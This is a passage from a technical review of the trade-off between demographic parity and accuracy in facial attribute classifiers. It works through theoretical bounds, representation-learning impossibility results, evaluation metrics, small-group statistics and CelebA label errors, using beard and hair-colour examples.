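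3. The left side is the base-rate gap and the middle term on the right is the demographic parity gap. By step 1, the two outer terms are at most Err_w and Err_m.

Rearranging gives

Err_w + Err_m ≥ base-rate gap − demographic parity gap

Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the result holds for every training method.

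The bound also weights both groups equally, whatever their size, whereas overall accuracy can hide the loss when one group is small. Suppose 90% of the people in a collection are women, none of them bearded, and 40% of the men have beards. A classifier that always answers "no beard" satisfies parity and is wrong about only 4% of people overall, but about 40% of the men.

In a longer version under the same title, Zhao and Gordon (2022) showed how to reach this limit by constructing a randomised classifier that satisfies parity and is as accurate as parity allows, assuming access to the best possible unconstrained classifiers. With more than two groups, such as several ethnicities, the minimum error has no simple formula, but linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can compute it.

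### Beards and hair colour

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 400 of the men and none of the women have beards. The base-rate gap is 40 percentage points, close to CelebA's. A classifier that makes no mistakes labels 40% of the men bearded and none of the women. To reach exact parity without changing the men's labels, it must wrongly label 400 women bearded. The table compares this classifier with alternatives that also never label a beardless man bearded.

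| Classifier | Women labelled bearded | Bearded men detected | Parity gap | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 400 | 40 points | 100% | 100% |
| Partial parity | 300 | 400 | 10 points | 85% | 90.6% |
| Exact parity, all beards detected | 400 | 400 | 0 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Exact parity, half detected | 200 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 68.8% |
| Always "no beard" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 50% |

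All three classifiers with exact parity make 400 mistakes, the minimum that the bound allows. From one classifier to the next, each additional missed beard is matched by one fewer woman misclassified as bearded, so plain accuracy stays at 80%. Balanced accuracy falls from 87.5% to 50% because faces without beards are four times as common as faces with them, so a missed beard lowers balanced accuracy four times as much as a false alarm. A developer choosing among these classifiers by plain accuracy would have no reason to prefer one that can detect beards.

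The encoder can reduce a penalty on the embeddings in the same two ways. It can place 400 of the women among the bearded men, or it can stop separating bearded men from the rest. Either change makes the groups look alike. A task loss that counts all mistakes equally only weakly favours the first option, while a loss that gives the rare class more weight favours it more strongly.

The base-rate gap is smaller for blond hair, so parity forces a smaller loss of accuracy. If 230 of 1,000 women and 20 of 1,000 men are blond, a classifier that detects all of them must also label 210 non-blond men as blond to reach parity. Its plain accuracy is 89.5% and its balanced accuracy is 94.0%. A classifier that labels only 20 people of each sex blond, all correctly, has the same plain accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 58.0%. When the groups are of equal size, the minimum loss in plain accuracy is half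 the base-rate gap. Experiments can test this prediction by varying the gap.

### The version for embeddings

Because the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings caps every classifier's parity gap, it can replace that gap in the bound:

Err_w + Err_m ≥ base-rate gap − TV(P_w, P_m)

The best possible probe for sex has a balanced accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, so an operator can reduce leakage until that accuracy falls to 70% for beards, or 60.5% for blond hair, before the bound forces any mistakes. At 55%, the TV distance is 0.10, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points for beards and 11 for blond hair. A trained probe may be less accurate than the best possible one, in which case the true distance is larger, and the forced error smaller, than the values calculated from the trained probe's accuracy.

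Zhao and Gordon state two further limits in the same theorem, using the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances, two other measures of how far apart distributions are. The Hellinger limit is half the square of the difference between the groups' distance in true labels and their distance in embeddings. The theorem assumes that, by both measures, the embeddings are no further apart than the labels; otherwise, squaring could turn a negative difference into a spurious limit. The total variation limit can be proved without this assumption, and it is the strongest of the three when the groups' embeddings match exactly. In the beard example, it gives the full 40 points, while the Hellinger limit gives only 11.

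### What the bound leaves open

The bound forces no mistakes as long as the parity gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap. Many unconstrained classifiers start with a parity gap that large because they use sex as a shortcut. The hair-colour classifier in the earlier table of invented counts had a parity gap of 26.4 points and a base-rate gap of 21, so the bound requires no loss of accuracy when a developer removes the extra 5.4 points. An encoder may still be unable to remove them without loss, given the information in real photographs. Zhao and Gordon left open which conditions would guarantee both a low error and a parity gap no larger than the base-rate gap.

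The bound does not apply to equalized odds, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates. The accuracy loss it forces is specific to demographic parity and to penalties that match the groups overall, and does not arise from matching them within each target class.

The bound also applies to the total number of mistakes, not the number that a penalty adds. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult dataset with and without an adversary attached to the last hidden layer. In that dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year, a base-rate gap of 19.7 percentage points.

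| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Minimum from the bound (points) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 | 84.3% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 | 83.4% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 | 79.9% |

Reducing the parity gap by 15.7 points raised the sum of the error rates by only 2 points. The unconstrained network already made more mistakes than parity requires, so the adversary could narrow the gap mostly by changing who was misclassified. Increasing the adversary's weight from 5 to 50 then raised the error sum by another 6.5 points but reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. The bound did not require this second increase in error, which came from the training method.

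Matching the groups' embeddings perfectly does not guarantee equal error rates. Zhao and Gordon proved that the difference between those rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the difference between the best decision rules for each group. If the rules are nearly the same and the labels contain little noise, matching the distributions makes the error rates nearly equal. In the beard example, the rules differ. Once 400 women share embeddings with the bearded men, the best answer for those embeddings is "beard" for a man and "no beard" for a woman, so the classifier that detects every beard is wrong about 40% of women and no men. On Adult, the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 at the highest weight.

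### When the same features carry both attributes

A base-rate gap is one form of dependence between the target and the protected attribute. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, observe that when the two depend on each other appreciably, an embedding independent of the protected attribute must predict the target less well. This also applies to continuous attributes, such as age in years.

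Accuracy can also fall when the base rates are equal, because the features that carry the target may carry the protected attribute too. Suppose half the women and half the men in a collection are blond, and the embedding is a single number that adds up a cue from the hair and a cue from makeup:

| Embedding | People with this value |
|---|---|
| 0 | Dark-haired men |
| 1 | Blond men and dark-haired women |
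| 2 | Blond women |

Suppose a face embedding takes the values 0 and 1 equally often for men, and 1 and 2 equally often for women. A classifier can predict hair colour with certainty at 0 and 2 but has to guess at 1, so its accuracy is 75%. Any transformation that gives both sexes the same distribution has to treat 0 and 2 alike. Half the people at each remaining value are then blond, so accuracy drops to 50%, even though the base-rate gap is zero and the Zhao-Gordon bound would permit a perfect classifier.

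Equalized odds loses just as much accuracy here. The true positive rate is the share of people the classifier labels blond at value 1 for men and at value 2 for women. The false positive rate is that share at value 0 for men and at value 1 for women. To make both rates equal across the groups, the classifier must treat all three values alike, so it can again only guess. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds without losing accuracy, but none is possible with these embeddings.

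This loss depends on the encoder, unlike the loss from unequal base rates. Retraining the encoder to encode only the hair cue would avoid the loss, but a post-hoc method cannot separate the cues in the stored number without knowing each person's sex.

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) bounds such losses by how far a transformation moves people's data. If a classifier's output changes by no more than the distance between two inputs, its expected error rises by no more than the average distance that the transformation moves an input. This bound is of little use for classifiers whose output jumps from one answer to another. For those, the paper defines a "cost of mistrust" as how much worse a user does with only the transformed data than a trusted party does with the original data, measured on an objective that combines accuracy and parity. The cost is zero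 when the transformation merges only people for whom the best decision is the same, but the cost can be as large as the objective allows when the transformation merges people who need opposite decisions, as 0 and 2 do above.

McNamara and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on two real datasets. They trained networks to remove sex from the Adult dataset, and African-American ethnicity from criminal records used to predict reoffending. As they gave more weight to the removal, the error on the target rose only slightly, and it rose least on Adult. They concluded that the loss can be small when factors unrelated to the group also predict the target. The loss may be larger for faces, because a face network mixes all its cues across hundreds of numbers, whereas tabular records list age, education and occupation in separate columns.

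*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives a more general result, based on a causal model of how bias enters a dataset. It proves that when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data, no method can both remove protected information that ordinary training would have encoded and keep the information that the task needs. The proof assumes no particular network. The same-distribution condition matters for CelebA because researchers usually test on more CelebA images. Using sex to predict hair colour may improve accuracy on those images but could reduce it on photographs in which the two are less closely related.

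### One embedding for many tasks

For a single known target, an embedding can hide the group completely without losing more accuracy than parity itself requires. In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) rank the people in each group by how likely they are to have the target attribute, cut both rankings into bands that hold equal shares of each group, and assign one embedding value to each band. In the beard example, the top band would hold the 400 bearded men and 400 women. Any classifier that uses this embedding must accept or reject a whole band, so it satisfies parity, and one such classifier is as accurate as parity allows.

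A band may have to split people with identical data, which the method does at random. In one small example by Agarwal and Deshpande, randomisation lowers the error of the best classifier with exact parity from 50% to 37.5%. However, the same person can get different decisions on different occasions, and the method requires knowing each person's group and the full data distribution.

With two targets, hiding the group can cost extra. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, prove this with four people and two unnamed attributes, here called glasses and smiling:

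| Person | Glasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|
| First man | Yes | Yes |
| Second man | No | No |
| First woman | Yes | No |
| Second woman | No | Yes |

In a group of two men and two women, one man wears glasses and smiles, and the other does neither. One woman only wears glasses, and the other only smiles. Perfect classifiers for both attributes would satisfy demographic parity, because half of each sex wears glasses and half smiles. But the two answers together reveal a person's sex, because they agree for the men and differ for the women. To hide sex, an embedding has to give each man the same value as a woman. Any man and woman differ on exactly one attribute, so the classifiers get at least two of the eight answers wrong. This 25% loss comes entirely from hiding sex, since parity alone requires no errors.

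Maio and Chaintreau also analysed a model in which every person receives n yes-or-no labels at random. The expected accuracy loss from parity grows in proportion to n, but the additional loss from hiding the group grows at least in proportion to 2^(n/2). Going from 2 labels to 10 multiplies the loss from parity by 5 and the lower limit on the additional loss by 16. This growth has to level off, since accuracy cannot fall below zero. The labels in CelebA are also far from independent, so the model does not predict how much accuracy would be lost by an embedding meant to serve all of them.

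The researchers suggest letting the embedding reveal some information about sex, provided that the most accurate classifier for each known target satisfies parity. In their random model, with about a million people and five targets, such an embedding exists with a probability of at least 70%, and it avoids the additional loss of accuracy entirely. It does not protect against a user who wants to discriminate or who predicts a new target.

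Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, call the search for an embedding that is fair for every later task "basically a futile effort". Their first result is that an embedding cannot guarantee demographic parity for all populations if it allows any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer. For example, a hair-colour classifier of this kind has a parity gap of 100 percentage points on a collection made up only of women it labels blond and men it labels not blond, or the reverse if either group is empty. This collection is an extreme case, and moving from celebrity photographs to another dataset would usually change the gap much less, but an operator would still have to measure parity again on the new faces.

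Their second result is for a fixed population and two targets that are not identical, at least one of which has unequal base rates. No embedding can allow perfect accuracy on both targets while ensuring that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both. Suppose the targets are beards and blond hair. If the embedding allows a perfect beard detector, a user could present that detector as a hair-colour classifier. Equalized odds for hair colour would then require it to select equal shares of blond women and blond men, and equal shares of women and men who are not blond. The detector selects no women, so it would have to select no men, but 40% of the men have beards.

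This proof depends on a malicious user, who deliberately applies the wrong classifier. Lechner and colleagues distinguish such users from accuracy-driven ones, who choose the classifier with the fewest mistakes. If an embedding allows perfect accuracy on both targets, an accuracy-driven user would choose perfect classifiers, which satisfy equalized odds. The result therefore rules out protection against misuse, but does not settle whether an embedding can serve several well-meaning users.

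McNamara and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion than Lechner and colleagues, but the two are compatible. McNamara and colleagues' limit on the parity gap is equivalent to the total variation limit, so it covers every later target. However, it holds only for demographic parity, and only on the population for which the data producer calculated it. Lechner and colleagues accept that parity is achievable under those conditions but object that the population rarely stays fixed.

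McNamara and colleagues also show that the parity gap between two groups can be small even when the ratio of their selection rates is large. A classifier that selects one woman in 1,000 and no men has a gap of 0.1 percentage points, yet everyone it selects is a woman. The ratio can be limited only if no embedding value, however rare, identifies a person's group with near certainty.

Later work has tried to make the achievable guarantees usable. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) lets the developer set a limit on unfairness and, with high probability, keeps every later model and task below it. Because the guarantee is estimated from a sample, it holds only for the population that the sample represents. *Fair Representation* (2021) aims to meet seven fairness criteria at once for tasks not known in advance. It can meet all seven exactly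 only when the known conflicts between them disappear, as when base rates are equal, and otherwise guarantees them approximately.

Methods without such guarantees can fail on new targets. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained existing methods on one target label and tested the resulting representations on others, using census and health-insurance data. On the health data, classifiers for labels only weakly correlated with the training label could have larger parity gaps than classifiers built without any fairness method. An embedding that looks fair for hair colour may therefore be less fair for another attribute, so a developer who plans to reuse it has to test it on each new target.

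## How the trade-off is measured

The theorems give the smallest loss of accuracy required for parity, but researchers need experiments to measure how much a fairness penalty reduces accuracy in practice. Each training run gives only one combination of accuracy and disparity, so they train the same network many times with different fairness weights and compare methods by the resulting curves of accuracy against disparity.

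### From training runs to a curve

A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers fix the dataset, the network, the target and the protected attribute, and choose a range of fairness weights that starts at zero.
2. They train the network at each weight several times. The runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the network and the order of the images.
3. They measure the accuracy and disparity of every trained model on images that it did not see in training, and average over the seeds.
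4. They plot accuracy against disparity and discard every point that another point beats on both.

Researchers commonly use five random seeds per weight, as Jin, Li and Feng (2024) did in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* and Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) did in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*.

Values of the weight λ are not comparable between methods. Sadeghi and colleagues multiply the task loss by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, so their λ of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1 in the objective used above. Penalties such as HSIC and MMD also differ in scale. Comparing two methods at λ = 1 therefore means very little, so it is better to compare their accuracy at the same disparity, which does not depend on the scale.

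Varying λ can also miss useful models. Sadeghi and colleagues note that any solution of the weighted problem also solves a constrained one, in which the developer caps the dependence on the protected attribute and minimises the task loss. However, a solution of the constrained problem may not solve the weighted one for any λ. Suppose three models have error rates of 20%, 17% and 10% and parity gaps of 0, 5 and 10 points. If the penalty is the gap itself, no λ selects the middle model, because one of the other two always has a lower total. A developer could outperform the middle model by using each of the outer models for a random half of the faces, which would give an error rate of 15% with a gap of 5 points if both models favour the same group, but many applications could not accept random decisions.

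### Choosing one point on the curve

Papers often summarize each curve as a single row in a table, and the rule for choosing that row can determine which method ranks first. In the following invented example, the unconstrained baseline has a balanced accuracy of 90% and a parity gap of 26 points.

| Fairness weight | Method A, balanced accuracy | Method A, parity gap | Method B, balanced accuracy | Method B, parity gap |
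|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89% | 16 points | 88% | 18 points |
| Medium | 86% | 10 points | 85% | 6 points |
| High | 78% | 4 points | 83% | 3 points |

Method A has higher accuracy and a smaller gap than Method B at the low weight, but the reverse is true at the high weight. A common rule is to choose the fairest model that keeps at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy, which here means at least 85.5%. Under this rule, Method A is the better choice, with a gap of 10 points against 18 for Method B, because B's medium model is half a point below the limit. If the limit were 90% of the baseline, or 81%, Method B would be better, with a gap of 3 points against 10. Method B would also be better under the 95% rule if its developers had tried one more weight and found a model with 85.6% accuracy and a gap of 8 points.

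Jin and colleagues use the 95% rule. They choose the model using a separate set of validation images and report its results on test images. For the CelebA label "Attractive", the baseline scored 84.6% (in average precision, explained below), so the limit was 80.4%. An adversarial method scored 84.0% with a parity gap of 46.9 points, and their own method scored 80.3% with a gap of 21.1. The rule allowed both methods the same loss, but the adversarial method lost only 0.6 points. Determining which method is better at equal accuracy requires the full curves.

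*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) used nearly the opposite rule for adversarial training on CelebA. Among the models that lowered the accuracy of a sex classifier by at least 1%, it kept the one that predicted the target attributes best. Without this condition, the search would have selected what was essentially the baseline. Because the condition is mild, the result shows how much accuracy on the target attributes is lost when a little information about sex is removed, and a stricter condition could only have increased that loss.

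### Accuracy on a rare attribute

Only 4.1% of CelebA faces have the "Mustache" label. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) reports error rates for a network trained two ways, first on the data as they are and then with both classes counted equally. The accuracy and precision figures below are calculated from those error rates and the 4.1% share. Precision is the share of faces the network labels positive that are positive.

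| Classifier | Mustaches detected | False positive rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49.5% | 1.1% | 96.9% | 74.2% | 66% |
| Balanced training | 96.6% | 8.1% | 92.1% | 94.3% | 34% |
| Always "no mustache" | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 50% | none |

Plain accuracy ranks the network with balanced training last, below a classifier that never detects a mustache. If the 95% rule used plain accuracy, that classifier would also pass it, with every disparity gap at zero. Balanced accuracy reverses the order. However, two thirds of the faces that the second network labels as having a mustache have none, and this barely lowers its balanced accuracy because those faces are a small share of all the faces without a mustache.

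Average precision accounts for false alarms and needs no threshold. It ranks all faces by the classifier's score, computes the precision at each true positive in the ranking, and averages the results. A random ranking scores about as much as the share of positives, which is 4% for mustaches and 50% for an attribute that half the faces have. Comparing average precision between groups with different base rates is therefore misleading. Park and He trained a network to predict "Attractive" and found that its accuracy was 92.0% for older men and 81.2% for young women, while its average precision was 39.8% for older men and 95.0% for young women. Park and He caution that the low figure does not by itself show that the network ranks older men poorly, since it also depends on how few of them have the label.

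*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* adjusts for the imbalance by giving men and women with an attribute the same total weight. Women make up 94% of the blond faces, so each blond man counts almost 16 times as much as each blond woman. A classifier that finds blond hair only in women can no longer score well. The adversarial training described above lowered this score, averaged over 34 attributes, from 74.7% to 71.9%.

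Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of target and group. In the invented hair-colour table, it is 50%, the share of blond men whom the classifier identifies as blond, although plain and balanced accuracy are both above 90%. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a classifier performs badly for any group, but the result can depend entirely on the smallest group in the test set, whose accuracy estimate is the noisiest.

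### Disparity at every threshold

A parity gap depends on the threshold used to turn scores into labels. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one group has four members who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, while all six members of the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so a measure based on mean scores shows no disparity. But with a threshold of 0.45, the classifier labels 20% of the first group positive and 100% of the second.

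Two newer measures cover all thresholds. If F_w(t) and F_m(t) are the shares of women and men who score at most t, then

- ABCC = ∫ |F_w(t) − F_m(t)| dt, from t = 0 to t = 1
- MCDP = the maximum of |F_w(t) − F_m(t)| over all t

ABCC, the area between the cumulative curves, equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds. MCDP, which Jin and colleagues proposed, is the largest gap at any threshold. In the example, the gap is 0.8 for thresholds from 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.2 for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. ABCC is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, and MCDP is 0.8. Each measure is zero only when the groups' scores have the same distribution.

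ABCC equals the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. Its weakness is that it can fall without any decision changing. For example, moving every score halfway towards 0.5 halves ABCC but leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 the same. The same change doesn't affect MCDP, which depends only on how the scores are ordered.

MCDP is sensitive to clustered scores. On a bank-marketing dataset, Jin and colleagues found an MCDP of 0.118 caused by many scores around 0.02. They therefore add a tolerance ε, taking the smallest gap within ε of each score and then the maximum of these values. A tolerance of 0.1 reduces the MCDP in the example above from 0.8 to 0.2, because the large gap exists only over a narrow range of thresholds. That gap would still affect a developer who chose a threshold in that range, so the tolerance makes sense only if such a choice is unlikely.

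The choice of measure changes how the methods rank in practice. Jin and colleagues' results for "Attractive" include FairMixup, which trains on blends of the two groups, and two methods that directly penalise ABCC and MCDP. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Method | Average precision | Parity gap | ABCC | MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 37.2 | 54.9 |
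| FairMixup | 80.7 | 34.6 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| ABCC penalty | 80.7 | 28.1 | 15.7 | 28.9 |
| MCDP penalty | 80.3 | 21.1 | 16.0 | 23.1 |

Of the three fairness methods, FairMixup has the lowest ABCC but by far the largest remaining parity gap. Jin and colleagues define their parity measure as the difference in mean scores. That difference can never exceed ABCC, but every figure in the parity gap column does, so the figures presumably compare the shares of positive labels at a fixed threshold instead.

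Han and colleagues re-evaluated existing methods with measures of this kind and found a stronger conflict between fairness and accuracy than the usual parity gap had indicated. ABCC and MCDP both measure only demographic parity, and Jin and colleagues leave a version for equalized odds to future work.

### Estimating the best possible curve

Trade-off curves rank methods against each other, but all the methods could be far from what is achievable. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti built U-FaTE to measure this gap by estimating two limits.

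The label-space trade-off is the best accuracy at each level of disparity for an oracle that knows everyone's true target label and group. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, this accuracy is 100% at every level of disparity, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. For demographic parity, it falls as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires.

The data-space trade-off is the best a classifier can do when working from the images, so it is never higher than the oracle's. The two curves divide the graph into three regions. Points below the data-space curve are achievable with the given data, points between the curves might be achievable with additional data, and no method can reach points above the label-space curve.

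U-FaTE estimates the data-space curve in five steps:

1. A feature extractor, built from the first two blocks of the image network ResNet-18 and one further layer, turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
2. With the extractor fixed, an exact formula gives the encoder that maximises (1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, A), where Z is the embedding, Y the target and A the group.
3. With the encoder fixed, gradient descent adjusts the extractor towards the same objective.
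4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, a small network learns to predict the target from Z, and its predictions give one accuracy and one disparity.
5. The procedure starts again for the next λ, with five seeds each time.

Dep is a simplified relative of HSIC. It sums the squared covariances between each coordinate of the embedding and a set of functions of the label. This simplification gives step 2 an exact solution, found by computing the largest eigenvalues of a matrix, and so avoids the instability of adversarial training. For equalized odds, the estimator computes the second term separately within each target class. When the target has two classes, the embedding is a single number. To estimate the label-space curve, the researchers also feed the true target and group labels into the network.

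The method extends an estimator by Sadeghi and colleagues that used the same kind of formula, but on features from an existing network instead of images, and only for demographic parity. In Dehdashtian and colleagues' comparison, Sadeghi's estimator was the most stable of the older methods and came closest to the data-space curve for parity, but it could not produce models across the whole range of disparity.

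On CelebA, the target was the label "High Cheekbones" and the groups were young women, young men, older women and older men. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the data-space curve was about 20 percentage points below the oracle's when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points below when it was strict, with a similar pattern on a census dataset. Since the oracle is 100% accurate, the estimated best accuracy on CelebA falls from roughly 80% to roughly 60% as the requirement tightens. About 45% of CelebA faces have the label, so a classifier that always predicted its absence would be about 55% accurate.

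Results were very different on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled with seven ethnic groups. With sex as the target and ethnicity as the protected attribute, the U-FaTE estimate of achievable accuracy was 96.2%, with an equal opportunity gap of 0.3 points. Three existing methods reached 91.0% to 93.4% accuracy with gaps of 1.3 to 1.7 points. The researchers concluded that this task has no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Even the demographic parity gap was only 3.1 points for the oracle, which was 100% accurate. This suggests that the share of women differs little between the ethnic groups in the data.

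Dehdashtian and colleagues ranked the methods on FairFace by their distance from the estimated limit. To compute this distance, they divided accuracy and disparity each by a maximum and then weighted them equally. The published distances imply a maximum of 1.7 points for disparity and close to 100 for accuracy, so disparity determines almost the entire distance. A method with 91.0% accuracy ranked ahead of one with 93.4% because its equal opportunity gap was 0.01 points smaller.

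### More than 1,000 pretrained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues then plotted existing models on the same graphs. More than 900 were image networks trained on labelled data, and the researchers fitted a logistic classifier to each network's embeddings. Over 100 more were versions of CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions. The CLIP models classified faces "zero-shot", comparing each image with a text description without any training on the target.

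The CLIP models predicted high cheekbones poorly and were all far from the data-space curve. The supervised models did better, and the more accurate ones tended to have smaller equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps. The best of them matched the estimated limit on accuracy, but only where disparity was high: above 11 points on those two measures and above 20 points on demographic parity. On FairFace, more accurate CLIP models were less fair, while more accurate supervised models were again fairer on equal opportunity and equalized odds.

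These correlations are compatible with a trade-off. Each data point is a separate model, and the models differ in size, design and training data. A better network can improve both accuracy and equalized odds but still lose accuracy when trained with a fairness penalty.

A few supervised models on FairFace did better than the data-space curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues think the large datasets used to train these models supplied information that the FairFace images lack. The curve could also be too low. They state that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the optimum and that its estimates are "likely to be suboptimal". The CelebA result also suggests that the estimates are too low. The network with ordinary training in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* classifies high cheekbones with about 89% accuracy, while the estimated limit starts near 80%. Extra training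 data might explain some of that difference, but the small extractor in U-FaTE is an obvious possible cause.

Evaluating the curves on the same images used to fit them also pushes the estimates up. The researchers did this to find the best achievable result, leaving out any loss on new data. The curve could therefore be too high for unseen photographs and too low for the images used to fit it. It is better evidence of whether accuracy and fairness conflict, and roughly how steep the trade-off is, than of how many points a given method could still gain.

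### Groups with hardly any faces

Every measure that conditions on the true label needs enough people in each combination of label and group. CelebA has too few people in some combinations of facial hair and sex. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* evaluated only attributes for which the validation and test images included at least one man and one woman with the attribute and at least one of each without it. Five attributes did not meet even this minimum: 5 o'clock shadow, goatee, mustache, sideburns and necktie.

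Even five examples are far too few to estimate a true positive rate. Suppose a test set has five women labelled as bearded and the classifier detects three. The measured true positive rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%. An equal opportunity gap between women and men computed from this rate is practically meaningless, and so is an equalized odds gap that includes it. Worst-group accuracy has the same problem, because the worst group may consist of those five women. For beards and sex, CelebA can be used to measure only the parity gap, the false positive rates, and accuracy among men.

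Blond men are less rare, but there are still too few for a precise estimate. They make up about 0.9% of the training images, so a test set of 20,000 would contain about 170. If the classifier detects half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points either way. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) simulated a similar case, in which the smaller group was 20% of the data, a fifth of each group was positive, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. It took at least 96,000 labelled examples to have a 95% chance of estimating the 5-point gap to within one point. A sample that size contains 3,840 positives from the smaller group, over 20 times the number of blond men in the test set.

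Error bars from repeated training do not capture the uncertainty that comes from a small test group. Testing five seeds on the same 170 blond men shows how much results vary between training runs, but a different set of 170 could shift all five results together. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a method that combines Bayesian modelling with guaranteed bounds to give valid uncertainty ranges for small subgroups. Reporting even a plain confidence interval for each group would improve on most tables in this field.

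### Errors in the CelebA labels

The labels themselves are uncertain. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* examined them in three ways. Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 images. The researchers also looked for contradictory labels in 5,068 pairs of images that showed the same photograph of a face. Finally, for attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, two people checked a sample of the original labels and settled any disagreements.

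| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradicted each other (of 5,068) | Errors where CelebA says the trait is present | Errors where CelebA says it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | not checked | not checked |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 | not checked | not checked |
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 | not checked | not checked |
| Gray hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
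| Beard (reverse of "No Beard") | 34 | 119 | 39.2% | 1.2% |
| Mustache | 22 | 79 | 9.6% | 7.1% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | not checked | not checked |

Hair colour is ambiguous because people disagree about where one shade ends and the next begins. Facial hair is easy to label consistently, but CelebA's labels often disagree with what the auditors saw. The auditors suspect that short hair on the chin caused many of these errors, though nobody outside the labelling company knows what instructions the labellers had.

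If the audit's error rates hold for all of CelebA, where about 17% of faces count as bearded, a classifier that recognised beards perfectly would agree with only 92.5% of the labels and have a measured balanced accuracy of about 80%. The ordinarily trained network in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* agrees with 96.7% of the labels and has a balanced accuracy of about 95%, so it must have learned some of the labellers' habits as well as the appearance of beards. A penalty that made the network follow those habits less closely would lower its measured accuracy, even if it recognised actual beards as well as before.

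High cheekbones, the target in U-FaTE's CelebA experiment, had the worst agreement of all 40 attributes, with the two annotators disagreeing slightly more than half the time. Yet the labels of duplicate images differed in only 7% of pairs, and networks can predict most of the labels, so the original labellers evidently followed some rule that the annotators did not share. The estimated curve therefore shows how much accuracy in reproducing that rule is lost as fairness increases.

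Labelling errors also matter most in the smallest groups. If labellers wrongly mark one woman in 1,000 as bearded and hardly any women have beards, most of the "bearded women" in the data are mistakes. A classifier that correctly classifies them as beardless would have a true positive rate near zero for women, and therefore a large equal opportunity gap.

Researchers have corrected some of CelebA's labels. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* released 37,565 images, some from CelebA and some from another collection, which annotators labelled by hand using detailed definitions of each kind of facial hair. *LogicNet* (2023) enlarged that dataset and cleaned CelebA's validation and test labels for facial hair and baldness. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) instead classes "No Beard" as a subjective attribute, partly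 because of its errors. Results on the original and corrected labels are not directly comparable.

### Disparity that returns on new photographs

A disparity measured on training images can disappear without the classifier becoming fairer. Sagawa and colleagues' hair-colour network had memorised its training images, so its equalized odds gap on them was practically zero. It still misclassified most test images from the worst group. Because its predictions for blond men and blond women in the training images were already the same, a penalty on the outputs within each target class would have had almost nothing to correct by then.

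Oversampling, which shows the network its rare examples more often, can make it memorise them more. In an experiment with photographs of objects from two sources, *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* found that oversampling lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the network overfitted to the few images from the rarer source. On CelebA, the same technique raised the sex-weighted average precision from 74.7% to 77.6%. However, that evaluation left out the facial-hair attributes whose rarest groups were empty, where repeating a few images would carry the greatest risk of overfitting.

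Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap on validation images introduces a subtler error, because that measurement tends to be too low. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and measures each gap with an independent standard error of 3 points. The smallest measured gap will average 4.4 points, but the chosen model's gap on fresh test images will average 10. In practice the models are measured on the same validation images, so their errors are correlated and the effect is weaker. But choosing the fairness weight and reporting the disparity on the same images will still tend to make the penalty look more effective than it is.

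## Measured costs for hair colour, facial hair and other facial attributes

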